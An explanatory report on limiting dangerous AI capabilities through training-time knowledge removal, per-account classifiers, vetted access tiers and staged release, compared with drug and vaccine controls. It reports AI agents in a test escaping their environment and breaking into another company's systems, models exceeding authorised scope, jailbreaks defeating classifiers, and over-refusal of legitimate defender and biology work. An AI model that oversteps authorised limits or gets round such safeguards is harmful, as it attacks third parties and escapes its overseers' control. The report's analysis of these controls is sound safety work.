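S(x) is the number of training steps that an ordinary model, trained on all the text, needed to reach a loss of x. A ratio of 1 on virology means the tested model predicts virology papers as well as the fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it predicts them as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for subjects the user should have access to and 0 for all others.

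No method gets the ratio close to 0, because a model that has learned English and general science can already predict much of a virology paper. The ratio can also make a small difference in loss look large. For example, if doubling the training lowers the loss by 7%, a model with a ratio of 0.6 has a loss only about 5% higher than the full model's.

### Testing the modules on sensitive subjects

The first trial used a model of 26 million weights and four topics from a collection of children's stories. With its module on, GRAM had an average ratio of 0.95 on the chosen topic, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one of the removed topics, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. It scored slightly lower than filtering on general stories (0.94 against 0.96).

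For the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of the four sensitive subjects, a total equal to 1% of the general text. Lisp, a rare programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The researchers compared five ways of producing five versions of the model: one with only general knowledge, and four that each had one of the subjects as well.

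| Method | Training, compared with one ordinary model | Weights to store, compared with one ordinary model | Removed subject after a little retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 5 times | 5 times | Mostly stays removed |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | The same | 5 times | Mostly returns |
| Filtered base with full copies | The same | 5 times | Mostly stays removed |
| Filtered base with adapters | The same | Somewhat more | Mostly stays removed |
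| GRAM | The same | Somewhat more | Mostly stays removed |

GRAM and adapters both performed nearly as well as filtering, on both the subjects they kept and those they removed, with a fifth of the training. The saving was fivefold because there were five versions, and it grows with the number of versions. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. GRAM kept its skill at virology when the researchers switched on all four, a combination that was never used in training. Adapters generally got worse when more than one was on.

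GRAM removed the sensitive subjects better than filtering and adapters did when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the base model learnt the sensitive subjects from it. GRAM switched on and updated everything for unlabelled batches. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters (lower means better removal).

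This may be GRAM's most useful result, because no classifier finds every dangerous document in a collection the size of the web. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. If they are right, the benefit depends on the missed documents resembling those the classifier caught. A real classifier is more likely to miss documents that look different, such as those in another language or with unusual vocabulary, and absorption may help less with these.

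### Larger models and the limits of the evidence

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training text in proportion to model size. GRAM and adapters performed similarly to filtering at every size. On the removed subjects, the gap between all three and the ordinary model widened as the models grew. The researchers think this is because small models mostly learn general language, which any text can teach, while larger ones learn more subject-specific material, which a filtered model can't learn from the remaining text.

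The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion weights, and the largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attributed to its settings. Resistance to retraining also improved with size, but partly because they used the same amount of retraining text at every size, about half a million tokens, which was less relative to the original training for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text, and nobody has tested GRAM against an attack of that size.

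No one yet knows whether the method also works at the scale of a leading commercial model, or what happens when the developer later trains the network to be an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the division between core and modules. The main results all use loss, which generally tracks usefulness, but predicting the text of a paper on computer security is a different skill from breaking into a server. Developers may also be reluctant to complicate an expensive training run.

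The most serious limitation is that, according to Roland and colleagues, no method of this kind may be able to separate overlapping skills cleanly. GRAM's modules divide text by subject, not by use. Its cybersecurity module learnt from research papers in that field, so switching it off removes knowledge that serves defence as well as attack. The method can give a hospital a model without nuclear physics, but it has not produced a model that can repair software without also being able to attack it.

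### Claude Opus 4.7

A week after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released the commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 and said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic did not describe the method or report how much difference it made.

The published scores do not settle whether the experiment worked. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, reports that the system card rated the model's cyber skills as roughly similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, it scored 73%, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also described the new model as notably better at software engineering, so one might have expected its cyber score to rise. The flat score could mean the experiment had some success.

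However, in a test of attacking the Firefox browser, the share of attempts that partly succeeded rose from 22.8% with Opus 4.6 to 45.2% with Opus 4.7. (Anthropic's next system card gives 35.2% for Opus 4.7, still well above Opus 4.6's figure.) Measuring the experiment's effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the experiment, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

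Cyber skills kept growing in later models, whatever the training experiment achieved. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% on CyberGym without safeguards, compared with 73.1% for Opus 4.7. In the Firefox test, it produced a complete exploit in 8.8% of attempts, up from 1.2% for Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 later showed the strongest cyber skills of any models Anthropic had released. Anthropic's classifiers had a much clearer effect than the training experiment, cutting Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%.

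### Hosted models and published weights

Before publishing weights, a developer should make sure they don't contain the dangerous knowledge. Data filtering has the best evidence for this. O'Brien and colleagues applied the same retraining to filtered models and to models protected by circuit breaking, and the filtered models took far longer to regain the dangerous capability. A filtered base model is just as suitable for release if the developer adds virology through separate adapters and keeps those private. The developer could then publish the base model for everyone and host the version with virology for selected users.

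A GRAM model with its modules deleted might do as well as a filtered model, and perhaps better if many labels were missing. But its core had some exposure to the sensitive text, so a developer should first test whether retraining on the scale O'Brien and colleagues used restores the capability. Unlearning is too easy to reverse to rely on alone, though circuit breaking is worth adding to a filtered model. Marking is unsuitable because it leaves the dangerous answers in the model file.

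With a hosted model, users can't alter the weights unless the developer offers retraining as a service, so how easily a suppressed skill comes back matters less than whether the developer can serve people with different needs. Modules and adapters both allow this with a single main model. Adapters are simpler and may be enough if each user needs only one sensitive subject, while GRAM is better when users need several. Marking could then make the model's refusals more precise for everyone else. With all of these methods, the skill remains on the developer's servers, so a thief who copied the whole system would get it too.

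Because a filtered model can still use information it reads, O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement for hosted models. The developer would train the model without the sensitive material and put that material in a separate database, which the model could search only when working for trusted users. The developer could correct or close the database without retraining the model. However, looking up facts may not replace skill built in training, and a user could copy out what the model found.

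Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is closely tied to its general ability, and none of these methods has yet been shown to remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to repair it. A developer that wants to publish such a model would have to remove much of what makes it useful, and must decide before training starts if it plans to do so by filtering the training data. Once it has trained a model on unfiltered data, it can train another from scratch, publish an older, weaker one, or keep the model on its own servers and control who uses it.

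## Restricting who can use the riskier capability

A developer that hosts a model can give different users different products without changing the weights, because it can choose which safeguard classifiers to run for each account and how to handle flagged requests.

Suppose someone asks for an exploit for a known software flaw. If the request comes from an ordinary account, the cyber classifier flags it and a weaker model answers. If it comes from an approved security firm, the stronger model answers because the developer has switched off that classifier for the firm. A biologist whose account has only the biology classifier switched off still gets the weaker model. A developer that can switch three classifiers on or off independently can make eight products from one set of weights.

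Refusals trained into the model are less flexible. They are part of the weights, so they apply to every account, and the developer must train a second set of weights to lift them reliably for some users. Anthropic's public and restricted models of June 2026 share the same weights but have different classifiers. OpenAI has combined classifiers with a second set of weights.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

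At launch, Anthropic covered three areas with Claude Fable 5's new classifiers:

- Cybersecurity: writing exploits, and the other work of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next.
- Biology and chemistry: most requests in either field, including harmless ones.
- Distillation: attempts to train another model on Fable 5's answers, which could spread its abilities without its safeguards.

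Anthropic reported that requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average doesn't show how much the rate varies between users. A lawyer might never see a fallback, while a virologist might see one every day. If biologists and chemists accounted for 4% of sessions and all of their sessions fell back, the average could still be under 5%.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks, as the test on viral shells suggested, and partly because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research. It prioritized a quick and safe release of Fable 5, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", rather than delaying the model until it had a more precise classifier.

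Much of that burden fell on biologists. Anthropic's protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Fable 5 had the same weights, but a drug company using it got answers from Opus 4.8 for most of this work.

Anthropic chose to approve some users for one capability at a time. The security partners who received Mythos 5 got cyber capabilities, and the researchers in the planned programme would get biology and chemistry capabilities. If Anthropic approves the wrong person for one programme, that person doesn't automatically get the riskier capability of the other.

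Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a programme that paid for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards on many kinds of request. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none, though longer attempts are harder to stop. A jailbreak found after the launch prompted the US government to impose export controls. It now fails in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

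Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, and the company can find the pattern only if it still has the earlier requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on these records and to log every time an employee looked at them. Customers still have to trust the company with their confidential data for those 30 days.

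Fable 5 had another kind of restriction for requests about developing advanced AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model still answered them, but Anthropic made the answers less effective without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. A hidden limit may be harder for evaders to probe, but it also prevents honest users from appealing or choosing another product, and they may believe the weakened answers.

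### How far Anthropic has narrowed the biology restriction

On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with internal and outside experts before retraining it. Fable 5 can now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and can give health workers more help with clinical tasks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

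The 85% figure is measured in requests, and people ask about blood tests far more often than they design molecules. The remaining fallbacks are therefore likely concentrated among professional researchers, for whom the restriction may have changed little. Anthropic reopened the parts of biology where needed uses were easiest to distinguish from dangerous ones. For the rest, the company was still promising in August to develop a trusted access programme that could serve many researchers.

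Anthropic defended the remaining restriction by citing its own tests, which indicated that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift", meaning help that is hard to get elsewhere, to a malicious user. It described the possible harm from misuse in biology as catastrophic. It also expected some false alarms to remain because the classifier has a safety margin. The classifier flags some requests that fall short of what Anthropic considers dangerous, since a dangerous request may be worded to look milder than it is. Honest users whose questions fall within that margin do not get the stronger model's answer.

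In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure for biology, which seems to describe the same update. It added that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

### OpenAI's access levels

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme as a pilot in February 2026. It expected that many models with strong cyber skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to benefit first. It offered $10 million in credits for defensive work and set up an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models. Approved researchers were still not allowed to steal data, make malware or test systems without authorisation.

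By May the company had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 declined to demonstrate the flaw with a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. An approved defender who made the same request got a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked on it. When asked to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even for approved defenders, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

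OpenAI can't tell from a request alone whether the user has permission to attack a website. It therefore requires stronger proof of identity for GPT-5.5-Cyber, limits its approved uses and monitors for misuse. It intended this first version to refuse less than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more skilled, so the access levels mainly gave users different permissions for similar skills.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into Daybreak Blue, which offers general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers specialist models that also help with advanced research and simulated attacks. OpenAI tested how often the models under each arrangement would respond to advanced cyber requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting past a login.

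| Model and access | Advanced cyber requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue switches off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. On the particularly advanced requests that OpenAI selected, removing the filters raised completion by only half a percentage point, because nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. OpenAI had to train a second model to reach 95% completion. In Saebo and colleagues' earlier benchmark, by contrast, filters caused nearly all refusals by closed models.

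These figures don't measure how useful Blue is for its intended work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs. They also count whether a model responded, not whether its answer worked. In OpenAI's skill tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits. But it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were too short. On the standard version of a harder exploit test, Sol did best under Blue access. Much of the difference between Blue and Red is therefore in which requests the models refuse. Sol has considerable attack skill in its weights, including skill that OpenAI does not offer to Blue customers.

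OpenAI checks applicants' identities, has them make legal declarations about their work, and monitors their use. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in, so a thief can't take over an account with a stolen password alone.

### Why the two companies draw the line differently

OpenAI argues for wide access because attackers will soon use AI at great speed, including in fully autonomous attacks, and defenders have less and less time to prepare. It acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry more risk, but considers "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders" crucial. In May, it said it would broaden access as it became more confident about who was using a model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission.

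Anthropic began Project Glasswing with a much smaller group and has put more emphasis on what a malicious user could do. Its strongest warnings concern biology, and some of this caution makes sense because giving honest users a head start helps less in biology than in cybersecurity. A defender who finds a security flaw first can repair it, and the repair protects everyone who installs it. A biologist who learns how a virus could become more dangerous may need years to develop a vaccine, and then people still have to take it.

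The companies are closer on cybersecurity itself. Both vet users and have said they want to admit more. Google has a similar arrangement in its Fairwind programme, which, according to Shao, offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Shao also notes that OpenAI sees security products as an important way to increase sales to businesses. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to favour wider access even if its argument about defenders were weaker, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

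### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits of a task

Vetting a customer doesn't prevent the model from exceeding the customer's instructions. A security tester may have permission to attack one server, but if the model also breaks into a neighboring one, it has attacked someone who never agreed to the test. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November 5, 2026 announcement of a specialist model, describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

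The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated its cyber capability "Critical", the highest level of its safety framework, compared with "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. On a test of exploiting specified flaws, it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1%. Yet when OpenAI tested it without the safety instructions it adds in deployment, the model exceeded its permitted limits in only 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

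This is a large improvement on a problem that had already led to real break-ins, but the result comes from OpenAI's own tests and has had little independent verification. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI's training included a simulation modelled on one of the summer's incidents, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. If the graded runs resemble that simulation, the model may do less well in unfamiliar situations. Even a rate of 0.07% would mean 700 violations in a million runs, and a more capable model can do more damage with each one.

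Daybreak Red gives approved customers far more than the public gets, but OpenAI still restricts how they use it. OpenAI blocks some requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, monitors whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and by default accepts requests from programs only if they come from approved networks.

### Thalidomide and isotretinoin

Drug regulators have had to allow needed products under restrictions for much longer. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, especially of the arms and legs, in about 10,000 children, and most countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. But it proved effective against a painful complication of leprosy, and later against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

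When the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998, it required the manufacturer to control distribution all the way to the patient. Doctors had to register to prescribe it, pharmacies had to register to dispense it, and patients had to enrol and accept the conditions. A woman who could become pregnant needed negative pregnancy tests before and during treatment and had to use contraception. Men had to use condoms, because the drug passes into semen. Pharmacists could supply at most 28 days' worth at a time, with no automatic refills, so nobody could get months of treatment after a single check.

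Known pregnancies under this system have been very rare, partly because most American patients take thalidomide for myeloma, which mainly affects older people. The controls have therefore rarely been tested on the patients most likely to become pregnant.

Isotretinoin is a harder test. It treats severe acne, often in teenagers and young women, and can damage a fetus's brain, heart and face. American manufacturers first relied on warnings and education, and later on stickers with which doctors marked a prescription as meeting the conditions. In March 2006 a central computer system, iPLEDGE, replaced the stickers. For a patient who can become pregnant, the original monthly routine went as follows:

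1. The patient has a pregnancy test, and the doctor enters the result in the system and confirms that they have discussed contraception.
2. The patient answers questions about the risk and names the two forms of contraception she is using, or commits to abstinence.
3. The pharmacist asks the system for authorisation and dispenses no more than 30 days' supply, within a few days of the test.

If any of these steps is missing, the system doesn't authorise the prescription.

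*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin et al., 2011) compared iPLEDGE with the sticker scheme among patients of a large Californian health organisation. Pregnancies exposed to the drug fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under the sticker scheme to 2.67 under iPLEDGE. This 14% drop could easily be due to chance, because the study included only 29 such pregnancies.

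National reports give a somewhat better picture. Tkachenko and colleagues (2019), in *JAMA Dermatology*, found that isotretinoin pregnancies reported to the FDA peaked at 768 in 2006, then fell to between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 to 2017. The new system may have caused part of the peak by uncovering pregnancies that would previously have gone unreported. The later decline could also reflect changes in how many women took the drug or which contraceptives they used. Neither study compares iPLEDGE with having no controls. Together they suggest that iPLEDGE may have reduced pregnancies, though it didn't eliminate them, and that its advantage over the simpler scheme is uncertain.

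A pregnancy test can show whether a patient is pregnant that day, but the system can't check whether she uses contraception for the rest of the month. Similarly, an AI developer can verify that an applicant works for a security firm, but not what she will do with an exploit. The developer's problem is harder because there is no test for malicious intent, and an attacker wants to cause harm, while most patients are trying to avoid it. But a developer that hosts a model can monitor every request and close an account at once, while a pharmacist can't track the tablets after the patient takes them home.

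The controls on isotretinoin also kept patients from a drug they needed. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not get into their accounts, and some patients had to interrupt treatment. The rules also required a patient who could become pregnant to wait 19 days before trying again if she missed her first window to collect the drug. In 2023, the FDA told manufacturers to remove this wait.

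### Blocked legitimate work

The tightest restrictions on AI can also keep people from getting help when they most need it. During the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, the company's responders could not get the help they needed from leading commercial models, so they used open-weight ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller, an architect at the security company Illumio, says that Daybreak Blue fixes this gap. It should help organisations that enrolled before they were attacked, but a company that first applies during a break-in may lose hours or days to vetting, much as a patient locked out of iPLEDGE lost treatment.

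Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders, not only Hugging Face, were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If blocked customers move to models with weaker safeguards, a strict classifier's own statistics overstate how much misuse it prevents.

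Anthropic replies that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, and that it started cautiously so it could loosen the classifiers later. Falling back to the weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive for people asking ordinary questions, since that model can usually answer them, but it helps much less when a researcher wants the stronger model's skill.

OpenAI has responded by giving approved users a less restricted product. The company quotes Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do some work that earlier models had failed to do over several weeks. OpenAI selected this testimonial, and Atkinson credits better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, so we can't use it to work out how much time refusals had wasted. But the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% on OpenAI's test followed researchers' complaints about refusals, so even customers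 OpenAI had already vetted had been getting many refusals.

### Unequal access

Gated access favours organisations that the AI developer already knows. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users of GPT-6 Cyber. A small but widely used program may have equally dangerous flaws, but the volunteer who maintains it may have nobody to handle an application for access. Approval also gives some security firms a commercial advantage over competitors still waiting.

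Money is another barrier. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million. That is roughly $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws it covered, which many volunteers could not afford even with permission to use the model.

Some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. How serious this is depends on how good those models are. The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested completed most of the risky jobs whose results could be checked, so attackers already have useful tools. But this isn't evidence that those models match GPT-6 Cyber, and if they don't, restricting it still keeps a more capable model from attackers. Blue customers would then be defending themselves without the best model, but the attackers probably wouldn't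 have it either.

OpenAI has responded with a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. It also says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI also runs the model itself and gives the results to the people who maintain the software, which may help small projects more than the other measures. It has disclosed 304 critical findings this way, with proposed patches.

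This form of decoupling doesn't require a less dangerous model. The maintainer gets a description of a flaw and a repair for it, but not the ability to attack other people's software. However, the developer has to choose which projects to help, and someone still has to review each repair. Review had already become the slow step in Project Glasswing.

### Errors in vetting

A developer that vets applicants can admit someone who will misuse the model or turn away someone who would have used it well. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants plan to misuse it. If the vetting stops 90% of them and rejects 5% of the honest applicants, 10 dangerous applicants get in and 495 honest ones are turned away. If stricter rules stop 99% of the dangerous applicants but reject 20% of the honest ones, only 1 dangerous applicant gets in, but 1,980 honest ones are turned away. The stricter rules therefore exclude 165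 more honest applicants for each additional dangerous one they stop.

These numbers are invented, since the companies don't know how many of their applicants are malicious, but they help explain why one policy may not suit every field. If one malicious user could start an epidemic, losing 165 honest users may be worth it. In cybersecurity, stricter vetting could increase the total harm, because the rejected applicants might have fixed flaws that other attackers will find.

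A good professional record may not be enough to decide who should get access either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes five cases in which Anthropic found users doing work that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, the kind of people an access programme for biology is meant to admit. Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm, but it banned their accounts. The bans may have stopped a dangerous project or cut off researchers who were doing nothing wrong.

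The companies mainly reply that approval is only the first check, because they continue to monitor approved users and can withdraw access. Security keys and approved networks make it harder for an outsider to use a vetted customer's account, though they do nothing against a dishonest employee. Monitoring can limit how long someone misuses a model, but the developer can't take back an answer it has delivered, and one working exploit or dangerous design may be enough to cause harm.

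### A capability that stays in the weights

All these controls leave the riskier capability in the model, so an attacker who gets past Fable 5's classifiers with a jailbreak gains the skill of Mythos 5. Jailbreaking a model trained on filtered data would give the attacker much less. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. This is a reasonable defence against criminals who need thousands of answers, but a weaker one against those who need only a few.

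The controls also have no effect on someone who steals the weights, so they can protect no better than the developer's security against theft.

Controls on customers also cannot stop a model from causing harm during the developer's own work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an OpenAI test, and no customer had asked them to do it. OpenAI has responded by training its newer models to stay within their authorisation, and by advising customers to run agents in isolated environments, with no access to important systems or the open internet. Goller thinks the second kind of control is the one that matters, because the enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". In his view, a customer must therefore be able to see what an agent can reach and contain it if something goes wrong.

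Gated access may also be useful only for a limited time. OpenAI justified Trusted Access in February by predicting that comparable cyber capabilities would soon be widely available, including in open-weight models. If so, restricting a strong model gives defenders a head start of perhaps months. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws they repair before attackers can find them with a model whose use nobody can restrict.

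## Releasing in stages

Besides vetting who can use a riskier capability, a developer can limit how many people have it at first and widen access only after seeing what happens. Everyone admitted to a stage still gets the needed component and the riskier one together, but staging limits how many people the package can harm before the developer notices, and it gives the developer time to learn.

Suppose a product harms one user in 1,000 and the developer wants to supply it to a million people. Launching to all of them at once would harm about 1,000 people. Starting with 10,000 users and stopping there would harm about ten, but this depends on the developer noticing those cases and acting on them. Before each stage, the developer therefore needs a question to answer, a way to detect harm, a rule for when to stop, and a way to withdraw the product. It should set the stopping rule in advance,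 because with customers waiting it may be tempted to explain away the first few bad reports. If the developer learns nothing between stages, it has only made people wait, which has its own drawbacks.

### How many users a stage needs

If a harm strikes each user independently with probability p, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a stage without any harm, the developer can ask how high p could be before such a clean result would have been unlikely. Taking 5% as the limit gives

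(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3, and

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Users, none harmed | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Chance that a harm of 1 in 10,000 would not have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 99% |
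| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | Less than 0.01% |

To rule out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, a developer needs to see no cases among about 30,000 users. If a stage with 1,000 users shows no harm, a launch to a million could still harm as many as 3,000 people.

The formula covers only harm that the developer hears about. If one case in five gets reported, the bound rises to 15/n and the stage needs 150,000 users. The stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. For harms that also occur without the product, the developer needs a comparison group to tell whether the product adds any.

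### RotaShield and its successors

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Around 2000 it killed an estimated 440,000 children a year, nearly all of them in poorer countries. In August 1998 the FDA licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, which contained weakened live viruses and came as drops.

In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 given a placebo. In this condition, one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, and the infant may need surgery. The difference could easily have been due to chance, since some infants develop the condition anyway. The FDA had intussusception listed on the label as a possible side effect, and the CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after the launch.

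That monitoring quickly detected a problem. By July 1999, after more than a million doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Later estimates were closer to 1 in 10,000. At that rate, we would expect only about one extra case among the 10,054 infants in the earlier trials, so those trials were too small to establish whether the vaccine raised the risk.

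The makers of the next two vaccines ran trials large enough to detect such a risk. The Rotarix trial enrolled 63,225 infants. Within 31 days of a dose, six infants in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group had intussusception. The RotaTeq trial enrolled about 68,000 infants and gave half of them a placebo. An independent committee reviewed each case as it occurred and could stop the trial if the cases crossed a preset limit. Within 42 days of any dose, there were six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group.

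RotaShield had been most dangerous soon after the first dose. None of the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq had intussusception within 42 days of their first dose, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 11,000. Monitoring of millions of children after licensing found that the newer vaccines do carry a risk, which the CDC puts between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 US infants, too small for the trials to have found. By the time researchers had measured it, they also knew that the vaccines kept tens of thousands of American children out of hospital each year, and the CDC went on recommending them.

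The withdrawal of RotaShield left American infants without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006, and poorer countries waited even longer. Where rotavirus killed many children, even a 1 in 10,000 risk of a bowel obstruction would have been small compared with the deaths prevented. American monitoring had measured the risk, but the vaccine's benefit varied greatly between countries.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

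CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Before July 2024, the company sent out two kinds of update. New versions of the program went through staged testing, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which the program used to recognize new attacks, went to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to keep an older version.

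On July 19, a content update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a template for recognising one type of attack, which had 21 fields when the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier content files had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, in memory it should not have read. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. The tool that checked content files before release was written to expect 21 values, so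 it passed the file.

CrowdStrike had already sent out several files using the same template without trouble, and it relied partly on that record. But none of those files had used the faulty field, so sending more of them would not have revealed the fault. A first stage of a few dozen test machines would have exposed it within minutes, because the new file crashed practically every Windows machine that loaded it while running an affected version of the program.

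CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet loaded it. But the replacement did not reach many of the computers that had already crashed, because they crashed again at each startup before they could download it. Technicians had to delete the faulty file from them by hand.

The company now releases content updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and lets customers decide when to receive them. It also made the program check the length of the list before reading from it, corrected the checking tool and hired two outside firms to review its code. It had sent content quickly because customers without the latest update are exposed to the newest attacks. But holding a file back for an hour would have done little harm compared with the damage on July 19.

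### Deliberate misuse

The rule of three assumes that later users resemble the early ones. Researchers studying a vaccine's side effects can make this roughly true by enrolling infants like those who will get the vaccine later, but the assumption is usually false for deliberate misuse of an AI model.

Suppose fifty vetted organisations use a model for two months and none of them attacks anybody. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of 6% on the share of users who would attack someone. This bound doesn't apply to the public, because the developer chose these organisations for being unlikely to attack anyone. Enrolling 30,000 vetted users would lower the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to the public.

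An attacker who has found a way around the safeguards may also wait until the model is widely available, since using the method during a small trial risks a ban and exposes it. Misuse can spread in a way that bowel obstructions in infants don't, because once one person publishes a working method, thousands can copy it the same day.

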